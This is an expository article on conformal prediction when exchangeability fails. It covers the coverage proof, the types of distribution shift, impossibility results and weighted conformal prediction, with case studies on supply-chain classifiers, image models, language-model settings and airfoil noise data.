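# Conformal prediction under distribution shift and violated exchangeability

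## What conformal prediction guarantees and how a shift breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the output of any predictive model to build a prediction set, which is an interval of numbers or a short list of classes that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Much of its appeal is that the model can be of any kind, accurate or poor, and the data can follow any distribution. However, the data points must be exchangeable, which means that the joint distribution of old and new points together is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are the main example. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, because every order is equally likely even though the cards depend on each other.

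In practice people calibrate on last year's records and predict this year's, or calibrate in one hospital and predict in another. The data are then no longer exchangeable, and prediction sets built for 90% coverage may cover 95% or 60% of outcomes instead.

### The method and its proof

Suppose a delivery company wants to quote arrival times with a margin of error. Split conformal prediction, the most commonly used version of the method, has four steps, presented here as in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2026).

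1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Take n other labelled points, the calibration data, and compute a nonconformity score for each: a number for how badly the answer fits the model's prediction. Here the score is the absolute error in minutes.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and 1 − α is the target coverage. The brackets mean rounding up.
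4. For a new point, return every candidate answer that scores no higher than q.

With 19 calibration deliveries and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7 minutes and the model predicts 32 minutes for a new order, the set runs from 25 to 39 minutes. With fewer than nine calibration points, k exceeds n, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

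The user is free to choose the score. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to a class will do. A bad choice makes the sets large, but it does not cost coverage. (Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by refitting the model for every candidate answer.)

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new point's true answer. The set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. We assume that k is at most n and that no two scores tie.

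1. Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q holds exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
2. **By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.**
3. So the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Only the line in bold uses exchangeability. For the delivery company the coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. Ties can only raise it.

The bold line also depends on how the company built its score. The scores are exchangeable because one fixed function turns each exchangeable data point into a number. If the model had trained on the calibration deliveries, it would have fitted them too closely, so their errors would tend to be smaller than the error on a new order, and coverage could fall short even without a shift.

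The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so any single set can give coverage above or below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws with no ties, the coverage from a single set of n calibration points has a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) whenever (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration points and 0.9 with 999. An observed coverage of 87% after calibrating on 99 points is therefore weak evidence of a shift, even when measured on a very large test set.

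Coverage also averages over new points. If nine trips in ten are short, the company could cover 92% of short trips and only 72% of long ones and still have an overall coverage of 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%.

### Lost coverage is a change in the scores at one point

Once the company has fixed its model and its threshold q, a new delivery can affect coverage only through its score. Write P for the calibration distribution, which produced the calibration data, and Q for the test distribution, which produces the new points. Then

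coverage after the shift = the probability under Q of a score at most q.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts its analysis from this identity. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) make the general point that any type of shift affects the guarantee through the distribution of scores.

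Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the absolute error. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold for 90% coverage is 1.645. Now suppose the errors change but the threshold does not.

| Errors under the test distribution | Coverage at threshold 1.645 | Threshold that would give 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (no shift) | 90% | 1.645 |
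| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 73% | 2.47 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 74% | 2.28 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.8 | 96% | 1.32 |

The 73% is the chance that a standard normal variable lies within 1.645/1.5 = 1.097 of zero. A constant bias of one standard deviation lowers coverage almost as much as errors that are 50% larger. A shift can also raise coverage, as in the last row, where the intervals are 25% wider than necessary.

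The identity depends only on the share of scores on each side of the threshold q. Tiny errors can become moderate and large errors can become enormous without changing coverage, as long as that share stays the same. One shift can therefore produce quite different coverage gaps (target minus actual coverage) at different targets. When the standard deviation rises to 1.5, a user who asked for 99% coverage has a threshold of 2.576 and gets about 91%, a gap of 8 points. The gap is 17 points for a user who asked for 90%. The stricter user may still be worse off, because misses are almost nine times as frequent as promised, compared with under three times for the other user.

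Hu and Su (2026) measured how a shift affects coverage in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated on the probabilities that four language models gave to the correct option when answering multiple-choice questions alone. They then asked the questions again after a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models in the conversation disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

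The coverage gap is the net share of items that cross the threshold q from covered to uncovered. In one of the three runs, under the unanimously wrong conversation, 19.8% of items went from covered to uncovered and 3.2% went the other way, which gives the measured gap of 16.6 points. Averaged over the runs, the gap was 16.1 points at a 90% target and 8.6 points at 95%. It vanished at 99%, but only because the threshold had become so loose that the sets excluded almost nothing.

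### The kinds of shift

The identity locates the damage without explaining where it comes from, and the possible repairs depend on the source.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of answers given an input stays the same. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) mentions models trained on data from strict laboratory conditions and then deployed in clinics. The delivery company could face such a shift if it expanded into the suburbs, where a five-mile trip takes as long as before but is more common. If long trips go from a tenth of orders to half, and coverage stays at 92% for short trips and 72% for long ones, overall coverage becomes 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%. If the company had covered 90% at every distance, a change in the mix of distances would not have lowered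 its coverage. But, as Yang and colleagues note, nobody can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution.

In *label shift*, class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu in January than in June, but flu produces the same symptoms in both months. Prediction sets that cover colds better than flu will lose coverage in winter, by the same arithmetic as for long and short trips.

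*Concept shift* means that the distribution of answers given an input changes. For example, a bridge closes, and the same order at the same hour now takes longer to deliver. If the closure adds one standard deviation to every trip, coverage is 74%, as the table above shows. Unlike the first two kinds of shift, concept shift can't be detected from the inputs. A company that sees only addresses and order times can't tell whether a bridge has closed in addition to any covariate shift. Yang and colleagues make the same point in terms of missing data, where the assumption that the distribution of answers given inputs is unchanged can't be tested without some further condition.

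*Drift over time* is a gradual change of any of these kinds. For example, if traffic gets a little heavier every month, each delivery comes from a slightly different distribution. The calibration data then have no single distribution to compare with the test distribution, and older calibration points are generally less representative of the test distribution than recent ones.

*Serial dependence* can break exchangeability even when every data point individually has the same distribution. For example, a courier who runs late on one order tends to run late on the next. Five late deliveries in a row are then more likely than the same five scattered through the week, so order matters and the bold line of the proof fails. Misses also tend to cluster, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the intervals during such a stretch.

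Real shifts mix these kinds, and the classification depends on what counts as the input. Hu and Su count only the question. By that definition, the questions and their correct answers stayed the same, and the whole effect came from the model scoring the same answers differently in a new context. If the input also included the conversation, this would be a covariate shift, but towards inputs that never occur in the calibration data.

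### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance, the standard measure of how far apart P and Q are, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Coverage is the probability of one event, that the score is at most q, so with a fixed score function it cannot change by more than the total variation distance. Correia and Louizos derive the bound in this form. If the distance is 0.1, coverage of 90% can fall to 80% but no lower.

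When the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 1.5, the distance between the two score distributions is 0.19, so coverage can fall by at most 19 points. It fell by 17 points at the 90% target, so the bound is quite tight here. The bound would be exact for a target near 77%, where the threshold is 1.21 and coverage drops to 58%.

People often apply the bound to the data rather than the scores, which can make it much looser. If a new camera stamps the date in the corner of every photograph, the old and new images have no overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound is vacuous. But a classifier that ignores the corner gives the images the same scores as before and loses no coverage. Computing a score never increases the distance, and Angelopoulos and colleagues remark that with high-dimensional data the scores may be fairly similar even where the data points are far apart.

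In practice, someone has to know the distance, which Correia and Louizos call impractical to estimate without the densities of the two distributions. Measuring coverage directly is easier but requires labelled points from the test distribution. With a few hundred of them, one can count how many scores lie below q.

A classifier scores every class, so even without labels, the true class's score must lie between the smallest and the largest. Correia and Louizos use this to bound the test distribution of scores. The smallest score is at most the threshold q when the prediction set is not empty, and the largest is at most q when the set contains every class. Coverage after the shift therefore lies between the share of sets that contain every class and the share that contain at least one. For a useful classifier, that range can be nearly as wide as 0 to 100%. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that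 such bounds may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift, and mainly use them as a quantity to minimise when adjusting the calibration data.

### Why no method can cope with every shift

It would be convenient to have a method that kept its 90% whatever the test distribution. Such a method exists, and it is useless.

Suppose a method guarantees at least 90% coverage for every test distribution Q. One possible Q puts all its probability on a single input x with a single answer y, so the method must include y in the set for x with probability at least 0.9. The same holds for every other answer, and the calibration data cannot help to choose among them because they may be unrelated to Q. With ten classes, the set must therefore contain at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 of them on average, and with real-valued answers its expected length is infinite. A rule that ignores the data, returning every answer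 with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise, meets the same guarantee with sets that are no larger on average.

Yang and colleagues prove that ruling out such wild cases and allowing only covariate shift does not solve the problem. In their setting, the analyst has labelled points from the calibration distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, and knows that only the input distribution has shifted, but not how. Any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α at a finite sample size, for all such shifts between smooth distributions, must include almost every possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. For real-valued answers, the expected size of the prediction set is again infinite.

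The proof uses hypothesis testing. Under covariate shift, once the input is known, knowing which distribution a point came from adds nothing about its answer. A prediction set that is valid under every covariate shift could therefore be used to test this independence, by rejecting it whenever the answer falls outside the set. Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that no test of this kind of independence can keep its false alarm rate below α in all cases and still detect violations more often than α. So even an answer from a quite different distribution falls outside the set at most a fraction α of the time, which forces the set to contain nearly every possible answer.

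These results concern guarantees that must hold at a finite sample size for a shift the analyst does not know. Other guarantees are possible when either condition is relaxed. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022), which contains a similar negative result, notes that the argument does not apply to a known covariate shift, where weighting the calibration scores can give a finite-sample guarantee. Yang and colleagues keep the shift unknown and accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. A third option is to specify in advance which shifts to protect against. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) obtains coverage for every covariate shift in a chosen family, provided the family is simple enough. If the family includes all covariate shifts, coverage is no longer exactly 1 − α, and the user instead gets an estimate of the actual coverage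 under each shift.

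## Supply-chain classifiers during COVID-19: how much coverage a real shift costs

The shifts in the previous section's table were invented, and the worst reduced coverage by 17 points. A real shift can reduce it by far more, or not at all, even for models built the same way from the same data. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured this on SALT, a data set of supply-chain records. Each of its eight classification tasks is to predict one field of a sales order, such as the payment terms or the plant that supplies the goods.

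For each task, Lee trained 50 classifiers on orders from before February 2020, each with a different random seed. The classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, which are long sequences of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Lee calibrated them on the earlier half of the orders from February to July 2020, then measured coverage against a 90% target on the later half and on orders placed after July 2020.

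### The adaptive prediction set score

This score for a class is its own probability plus the probabilities of all more probable classes. If a model gives four possible payment terms the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, their scores are 0.70, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00, so with a threshold of 0.95 the prediction set contains the first two. When the model spreads its probability over more classes, more of them fit under the threshold and the set grows.

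The score can leave the prediction set empty when the model is confident. If the model gives its top class a probability of 0.97, even that class scores above the 0.95 cutoff. Some software adds the top class back to prevent this.

### One shift, eight different losses

| Field to predict | Classes | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop (points) | Reliance on top feature |
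|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
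| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

The coverages are averages over the 50 seeds. The drop is the difference between two measured coverages, so it differs from the coverage gap. The sales group has the largest gap, 77.6 points, while coverage for the sales office exceeds its target in both periods.

Coverage for the sales group was already down to 83.6% before August. Lee considers this normal for a task with 459 classes, but a more likely reason is that the orders were already changing between the earlier and later halves of the period. The conformal guarantee does not depend on the number of classes, and with 35,737 calibration orders the standard deviation from the Beta formula is under 0.2 points, too small to explain the drop.

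Whether a model kept its coverage could also depend on the random seed. For the sales group, mean coverage after July was 12.4% but the median was 0.5%, so most models covered almost nothing and a few did well. For the shipping point, the median was 89.9%, and a minority of failed models pulled the mean down to 72.7%.

Lee also ran a placebo test, with training data from 2018, calibration data from the first half of 2019 and test data from the second half. No task lost more than 2.0 points of coverage. Because a few months alone made little difference, the pandemic is a plausible cause, although comparing two periods can't rule out some other change in 2020.

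### Why the losses differ so much

A shift reduces coverage only when it moves scores across the threshold. For one seed per task, Lee measured the shift in the whole score distribution with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all possible thresholds, between the shares of calibration and test scores below the threshold. Coverage therefore cannot change by more than this distance at any target.

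The distance was almost the same for payment terms (0.75) and the plant (0.74), but coverage fell by 77 points for payment terms and 11 for the plant. (The 77 can exceed the distance because it averages over all 50 seeds.) Coverage falls only when scores rise above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a rise from 0.90 to 0.97 reduces coverage, while a larger rise from 0.70 to 0.90 has no effect. The sales office had the largest distance, 0.99, but lost almost no coverage. Its average score rounded to 1.00 in both periods, so nearly all the changes were tiny and did not push scores above the threshold.

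On the three worst tasks, scores rose past the threshold while the models became more confident. Lee tracked the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. Entropy fell after July on those three tasks and rose on the other four that Lee compared. Lee concludes that the models became confidently wrong. If a model puts 0.97 on the wrong class, the true class scores above 0.97 and is left out of the prediction set.

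Lee's accuracy figures do not fit this account well. Between validation and test, accuracy rose by 11.9 points for the shipping condition, 4.0 for payment terms and 1.0 for the sales group. Under this score, a prediction that gives the correct class 0.97 also counts as a miss, because the set is empty. Some of the collapse in coverage may therefore come from correct predictions that the score excluded. If so, returning the top class whenever the set is empty would recover that coverage with almost no downside.

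### Warning signs before deployment

Lee tested whether a company could use three standard shift detectors to predict which of its eight classifiers would fail. One trains a classifier to tell old data from new, another (maximum mean discrepancy) compares how similar points are within and between the two samples, and the third (the population stability index) compares frequencies bin by bin. All three detected a shift in all eight tasks, and their scores' correlation with the drop in coverage was at most 0.19. The result for the index is the weakest, because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, while the customary cut-off is 0.1.

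The classifier could tell the periods apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. If old and new orders are equally common, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.998, and the bound from the previous section allows almost any coverage on every task. But the difference between the periods may not affect the scores, as with the date stamp on the photographs.

Lee proposes measuring how much a model relies on its most important feature. The measure uses SHAP values, a standard tool for explaining predictions, which divide each prediction among the model's features. Lee averages the absolute SHAP values for each feature, then divides the largest average by the sum of all the averages. For payment terms, the result is 54.2%. The idea is that a model that relies heavily on one feature has little other information to use when that feature takes unfamiliar values.

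Ranking the eight tasks by reliance and by drop gives nearly the same order. The ranks match for two tasks, differ by 1 for five and differ by 3 for the sales office, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/(8 × 63) = 0.833. Lee then added eight data sets from other fields, and the correlation over all 16 was 0.853.

There are several reasons to treat this as a promising lead and no more:

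- Eight tasks are few, and the result depends on how one measures the loss. With the coverage gap in place of the drop, the sales group moves to first place and the correlation falls to 0.69, which is not significant at the 5% level.
- Lee tried five measures of concentration, and only reliance on the single top feature reached significance. After correction for the five attempts, its p-value is 0.050.
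- Four of the eight added data sets had no real shift, so a model could hardly lose coverage on them. Among the other four, a forest-cover task with 49.8% reliance lost 81.8 points, as the theory predicts. A network-attack task with only 21.1% reliance lost 15.9 points on average, and as many as 73.5 for some seeds.
- The correlation is specific to gradient-boosted trees. It was 0.67 and 0.55 for two other boosting programs, 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a small neural network, and none of these was significant.

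The loss of coverage also depends heavily on which program trained the model, not just on the data. On the shipping condition, Lee's main models lost 71.6 points of coverage, while a model from the boosting program CatBoost lost 1.1. On the shipping point, the main models lost 18.5 points and CatBoost lost 61.8.

It is also unclear why the top feature mattered. For the shipping condition and the sales group, the top feature was the sales document number, and the training and test periods had only about 2% of these numbers in common. But document numbers are new in any later period, including the calibration period and the 2019 placebo, when coverage held up. For the sales office, Lee credits a stable feature, the sales organisation, with preventing a loss, but one table gives this feature an overlap of 0.61 and another lists it as completely shifted. This is all one author's analysis, and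 the proposed alarm level of 40% reliance comes from the same eight tasks.

Retraining every quarter raised coverage for the shipping condition by 18.9 points, with a p-value of 0.036 from a single seed. Lee tested retraining on three tasks, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.11, so the gain could be due to chance. Coverage for payment terms rose by 15.5 points, which was also not significant, and coverage for the sales group rose from 0.0% to 2.2%.

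Changing the score helped in some cases. A regularised version, which adds a penalty for every class far down the list, cut the coverage drop for the sales group from 73.5 points to 10.4, but its prediction sets contained 232 of the 459 classes on average. It made the drop slightly worse for the shipping condition.

### Image classifiers on corrupted and re-collected photographs

Many things changed at once in the supply-chain data, whereas researchers can change images in one way at a time and control the strength of the change. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated six image classifiers on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They kept the thresholds fixed and tested on altered or newly collected images. The figures below are for the simplest score,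 one minus the class's probability.

| Classifier | Original images | Contrast change, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 81% | 75% | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| ViT-B | 90% | 85% | 84% | 80% | 64% | 28% |
| DeiT-S | 90% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 78% | 63% |

ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, while ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers. ResNet-50 lost nine points of coverage under even the mildest change. ViT-B is more accurate than DeiT-S on the original photographs (85% against 81%), but it lost far more coverage at the highest level. The type of change also matters, since ResNet-50 kept 76% coverage under the strongest brightness change.

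Coverage can fall even when nobody has deliberately damaged the images. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure, coverage was about 81% for all six classifiers, although their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. On drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, coverage was 50% to 58%.

With this score, prediction sets can shrink even as coverage falls, so users can't rely on larger sets to tell them when a model is doing badly. Averaged over the five contrast levels, ViT-B's coverage was 68%, while its sets shrank from 1.19 classes to 1.04. The adaptive score from Lee's study kept ViT-B's coverage at 91% on these images, but with 83 classes per set.

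### Adjusting the sets with unlabelled images

After a shift, there are usually many new images but few labels. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the model's uncertainty on the new images to decide how much to enlarge the prediction sets. Let τ be the lowest probability at which the calibrated method includes a class.

1. Compute the entropy of the prediction for every unlabelled test image, which is −Σ p log p over the classes.
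2. Take u, the 90th percentile of these entropies (for a 90% target).
3. Include every class whose probability times max(1, u) is at least τ.

If τ is 0.12 and u is 2, the effective cut-off falls to 0.06. A stronger variant uses u² and lowers the cut-off to 0.03. The table gives coverage, with the average set size in brackets.

| Test images | No adjustment | Factor u | Factor u² |
|---|---|---|---|
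| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 86% (4.2) | 91% (7.6) |
| Drawings and other renditions | 50% (3.4) | 61% (9.1) | 72% (23.3) |
| Wildlife camera traps | 84% (3.9) | 84% (3.8) | 88% (5.5) |
| Microscope images of cells | 84% (82) | 87% (105) | 90% (137) |
| Satellite images | 87% (6.2) | 93% (10.3) | 96% (15.3) |

The adjustment helps on every data set, falls well short on the hardest one and overshoots on satellite images. Kasa and colleagues also updated the model on the new images, changing its parameters slightly to make its predictions more confident. Combined with the factor u², this raised coverage on the renditions to 80%, with smaller sets (16.1). At the highest level of contrast change, coverage was 9% without any adjustment, 60% with the factor alone and 87% with both.

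The method has no coverage guarantee because of the impossibility results in the previous section. It relies on the empirical pattern that entropy rises when the true class becomes less probable. In Lee's three worst tasks, entropy fell while coverage collapsed, so the adjustment would have been weakest on the tasks that most needed it. The factor also depends only on the model's uncertainty on the new data, not on how much that uncertainty has changed, so a model that was always unsure gets larger sets even without a shift.

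Adaptive online methods, which adjust the threshold each time a true label arrives, can work without such a pattern. However, in Kasa and colleagues' tests on gradually changing images, the ones that held 90% coverage produced prediction sets averaging 101 to 417 classes.

### Language models whose settings change

Coverage can also fall when the data stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, varying only quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature controls how extreme the model's probabilities are.

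Changing only the temperature after calibration can break the coverage guarantee. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06. The second option's score, which is one minus its probability, rises from 0.80 to 0.94. With a threshold of 0.85 from calibration at temperature 1, the prediction set no longer includes that option, even though the model still ranks the two options in the same order.

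Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.5 and calibrated in each of 12 combinations of settings. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, coverage averaged 90.2% when the calibration settings matched those used to run the models. It averaged 63.9% over the 11 mismatched combinations and 50.8% for the worst of them. On a test of common-sense questions, coverage under mismatch averaged 82.7%.

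The results were most sensitive at low temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures the models might run at, the MMLU-Pro figure under mismatch was 84.2%. They attribute part of the damage to quantization, but their mismatched combinations usually differ in temperature too, so the averages do not isolate the effect of quantization.

This failure is unusually easy to repair because the operator controls its cause. Recalibrating under the settings in use restores the coverage guarantee. If the settings may vary, the operator can calibrate under each combination of settings and use the largest threshold. This brought coverage back to target in nearly all cases, but it made the prediction sets larger.

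### Vision-language models and the classes an average hides

A vision-language model classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes, so it needs no training on those classes. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated three such models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. With the adaptive score, coverage was about 86% for all three, a loss of only four points.

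However, between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had none. Small samples do not explain this, because when Sharma and Dutta simulated a method with true coverage of 90% in every class and 50 sketches per class, almost no class fell below 70% by chance.

The failing classes were mostly those whose sketches the model misclassified. Across classes, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on the sketches, but at most 0.19 with anything Sharma and Dutta measured on the original photographs. A user with only the calibration data therefore had almost no way to predict which classes would fail. Larger models were more accurate and returned smaller sets, but about as many of their classes had coverage below 70%.

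Computing a separate threshold for each class from the photographs left the worst class with zero coverage, as did a method that used unlabelled sketches to bring overall coverage back to 90%. Only labelled sketches of every class helped substantially. With 15 per class, or 15,000 labels in total, coverage of the worst class reached about 53%.

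## Airfoil noise: correcting a known change in the inputs

Unlike most of the repairs in the previous section, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage without new labels if only the distribution of inputs has changed and the user knows how it changed. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method and tried it on noise measurements from NASA airfoils (wing cross-sections).

The method counts each calibration point in proportion to how much more common its input has become. The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

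w(x) = probability (or density) of x under the test distribution ÷ probability (or density) of x under the calibration distribution.

When the delivery company expands into the suburbs and long trips rise from a tenth of orders to half, each long trip gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each short trip gets weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

### The weighted threshold

Ordinary split conformal prediction in effect gives each of the n calibration points and the new point a weight of 1/(n + 1). The new point's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

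Weighted conformal prediction changes only the shares. For a new input x, calibration point i gets

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new point gets w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is again the smallest value at which the shares reach 1 − α, which makes it a weighted quantile of the scores. Multiplying all weights by a constant leaves the shares as they were, so the user only needs to know the likelihood ratio up to a constant factor.

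Suppose the company has nine calibration trips. Six are short, with errors of 1 to 6 minutes, and three are long, with errors of 7 to 9 minutes. Long trips have become three times as common relative to short ones, so we can give each short trip a weight of 1 and each long trip a weight of 3. A new order comes in for a long trip, which also gets a weight of 3, so the weights add up to 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 3 = 18.

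| Score | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 each | 5.6% each | 33.3% (at score 6) |
| 7 | 3 | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| New point (infinite) | 3 | 16.7% | 100% |

At a target of 80%, the ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest score, 8. The weighted running total at 8 is 66.7%, so the threshold rises to 9. At a target of 90%, the ordinary threshold is 9, but the weighted threshold is infinite because the nine calibration points together have only 83.3% of the weight. The prediction set then contains every possible arrival time.

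The threshold also depends on the new input. If the new order were for a short trip, with weight 1, the weights would add up to 16 and the calibration points would hold 15/16 = 94% of the total. The threshold for 90% would then be 9.

The set becomes infinite whenever the new point's share of the total weight exceeds α. At a 90% target, this happens when its weight is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. An infinite set is useless as a prediction, but it shows that the calibration data contain too few points like the new one.

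### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof in the first section used exchangeability to show that the new score is equally likely to have any rank. Tibshirani and colleagues replace that step with a calculation in which we know the values of all n + 1 points, z₁ to zₙ₊₁, but not which of them is the new one.

1. Write p for the density of the calibration distribution and q for that of the test distribution. If zᵢ is the new point, the density of the whole arrangement is q(zᵢ) times the product of p(zⱼ) over all the other points.
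2. Under covariate shift, the distribution of answers given an input is the same in p and q, so it cancels and q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ) = w(xᵢ). The density in step 1 is therefore w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all n + 1 points.
3. That product is the same whichever point is new. **So the probability that zᵢ is the new point is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights.**
4. Given the unordered set of points, the new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with exactly the shares defined above. It is at most their weighted (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
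5. The user has to put the new point's share at infinity instead of at its actual score. This can only raise the threshold, so it cannot lose coverage.
6. Since the guarantee holds for every unordered set, it also holds on average over all of them.

With equal weights, the bold line gives 1/(n + 1) for every point, which is the ordinary case.

Step 2 of the proof fails under concept shift, and no weighting of inputs can repair that. The proof also requires finite weights, so every kind of input that occurs under the test distribution must be possible under the calibration distribution. If the company never calibrated on trips over ten miles, it can't use weights to learn how wrong its model is about them.

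The upper limit on coverage in ordinary conformal prediction does not carry over to the weighted method. A single point can hold far more than 1/(n + 1) of the total weight, such as the 16.7% in the example, and Tibshirani and colleagues see no useful upper bound on coverage without further conditions on the weights. Coverage may therefore be considerably higher than the user asked for.

### The airfoil experiment

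The airfoil data set has 1,503 measurements. The task is to predict the sound pressure level from five inputs: the logarithm of the frequency, the angle of attack, the chord length, the air speed and the logarithm of a thickness measured on the suction side. In each of 5,000 trials, Tibshirani and colleagues split the data at random, then fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the points, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half.

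To create a covariate shift, they drew a second test set from the first, choosing points with probability proportional to

w(x) = exp(−log frequency + log thickness).

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. If the logarithms are natural, the weight is the thickness divided by the frequency, so halving the frequency makes a measurement twice as likely to enter the shifted test set. The measurements do not change, so the distribution of answers given an input stays the same and the weights are known exactly.

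| Method (90% target) | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |

The shift cost ordinary conformal prediction eight points because the spread of the noise level varies with frequency and thickness, and the tilt favours regions where the regression does worse. Weighting recovered the lost coverage. (Weights estimated from the inputs also worked well here.)

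However, coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weighted method than it did for the ordinary method without a shift. A few heavily weighted points largely determine the threshold, so the calibration data behave like a smaller sample. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

taken over the calibration points. For the nine delivery trips, this is (6 × 1 + 3 × 3)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 3²) = 225/33, or about 6.8. With equal weights it would be 9.

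The loss of precision can be large. By the Beta formula from the first section, coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points with 376 calibration examples, roughly a quarter of the airfoil data. If the weights reduced the effective sample size to 100, the standard deviation would be about 3 percentage points.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this explanation. In each trial they computed n̂, picked that many calibration points at random and ran ordinary conformal prediction on the unshifted test data. The spread of coverages closely matched that of the weighted method, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

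The weighted intervals were also longer than the ordinary intervals from these reduced samples. Tibshirani and colleagues fitted the regression to unshifted data and did not adjust it for the shift, so it predicted the shifted points less well. Weighting makes the intervals wide enough to allow for a poor model's errors, but it does not improve the model's predictions under the test distribution.

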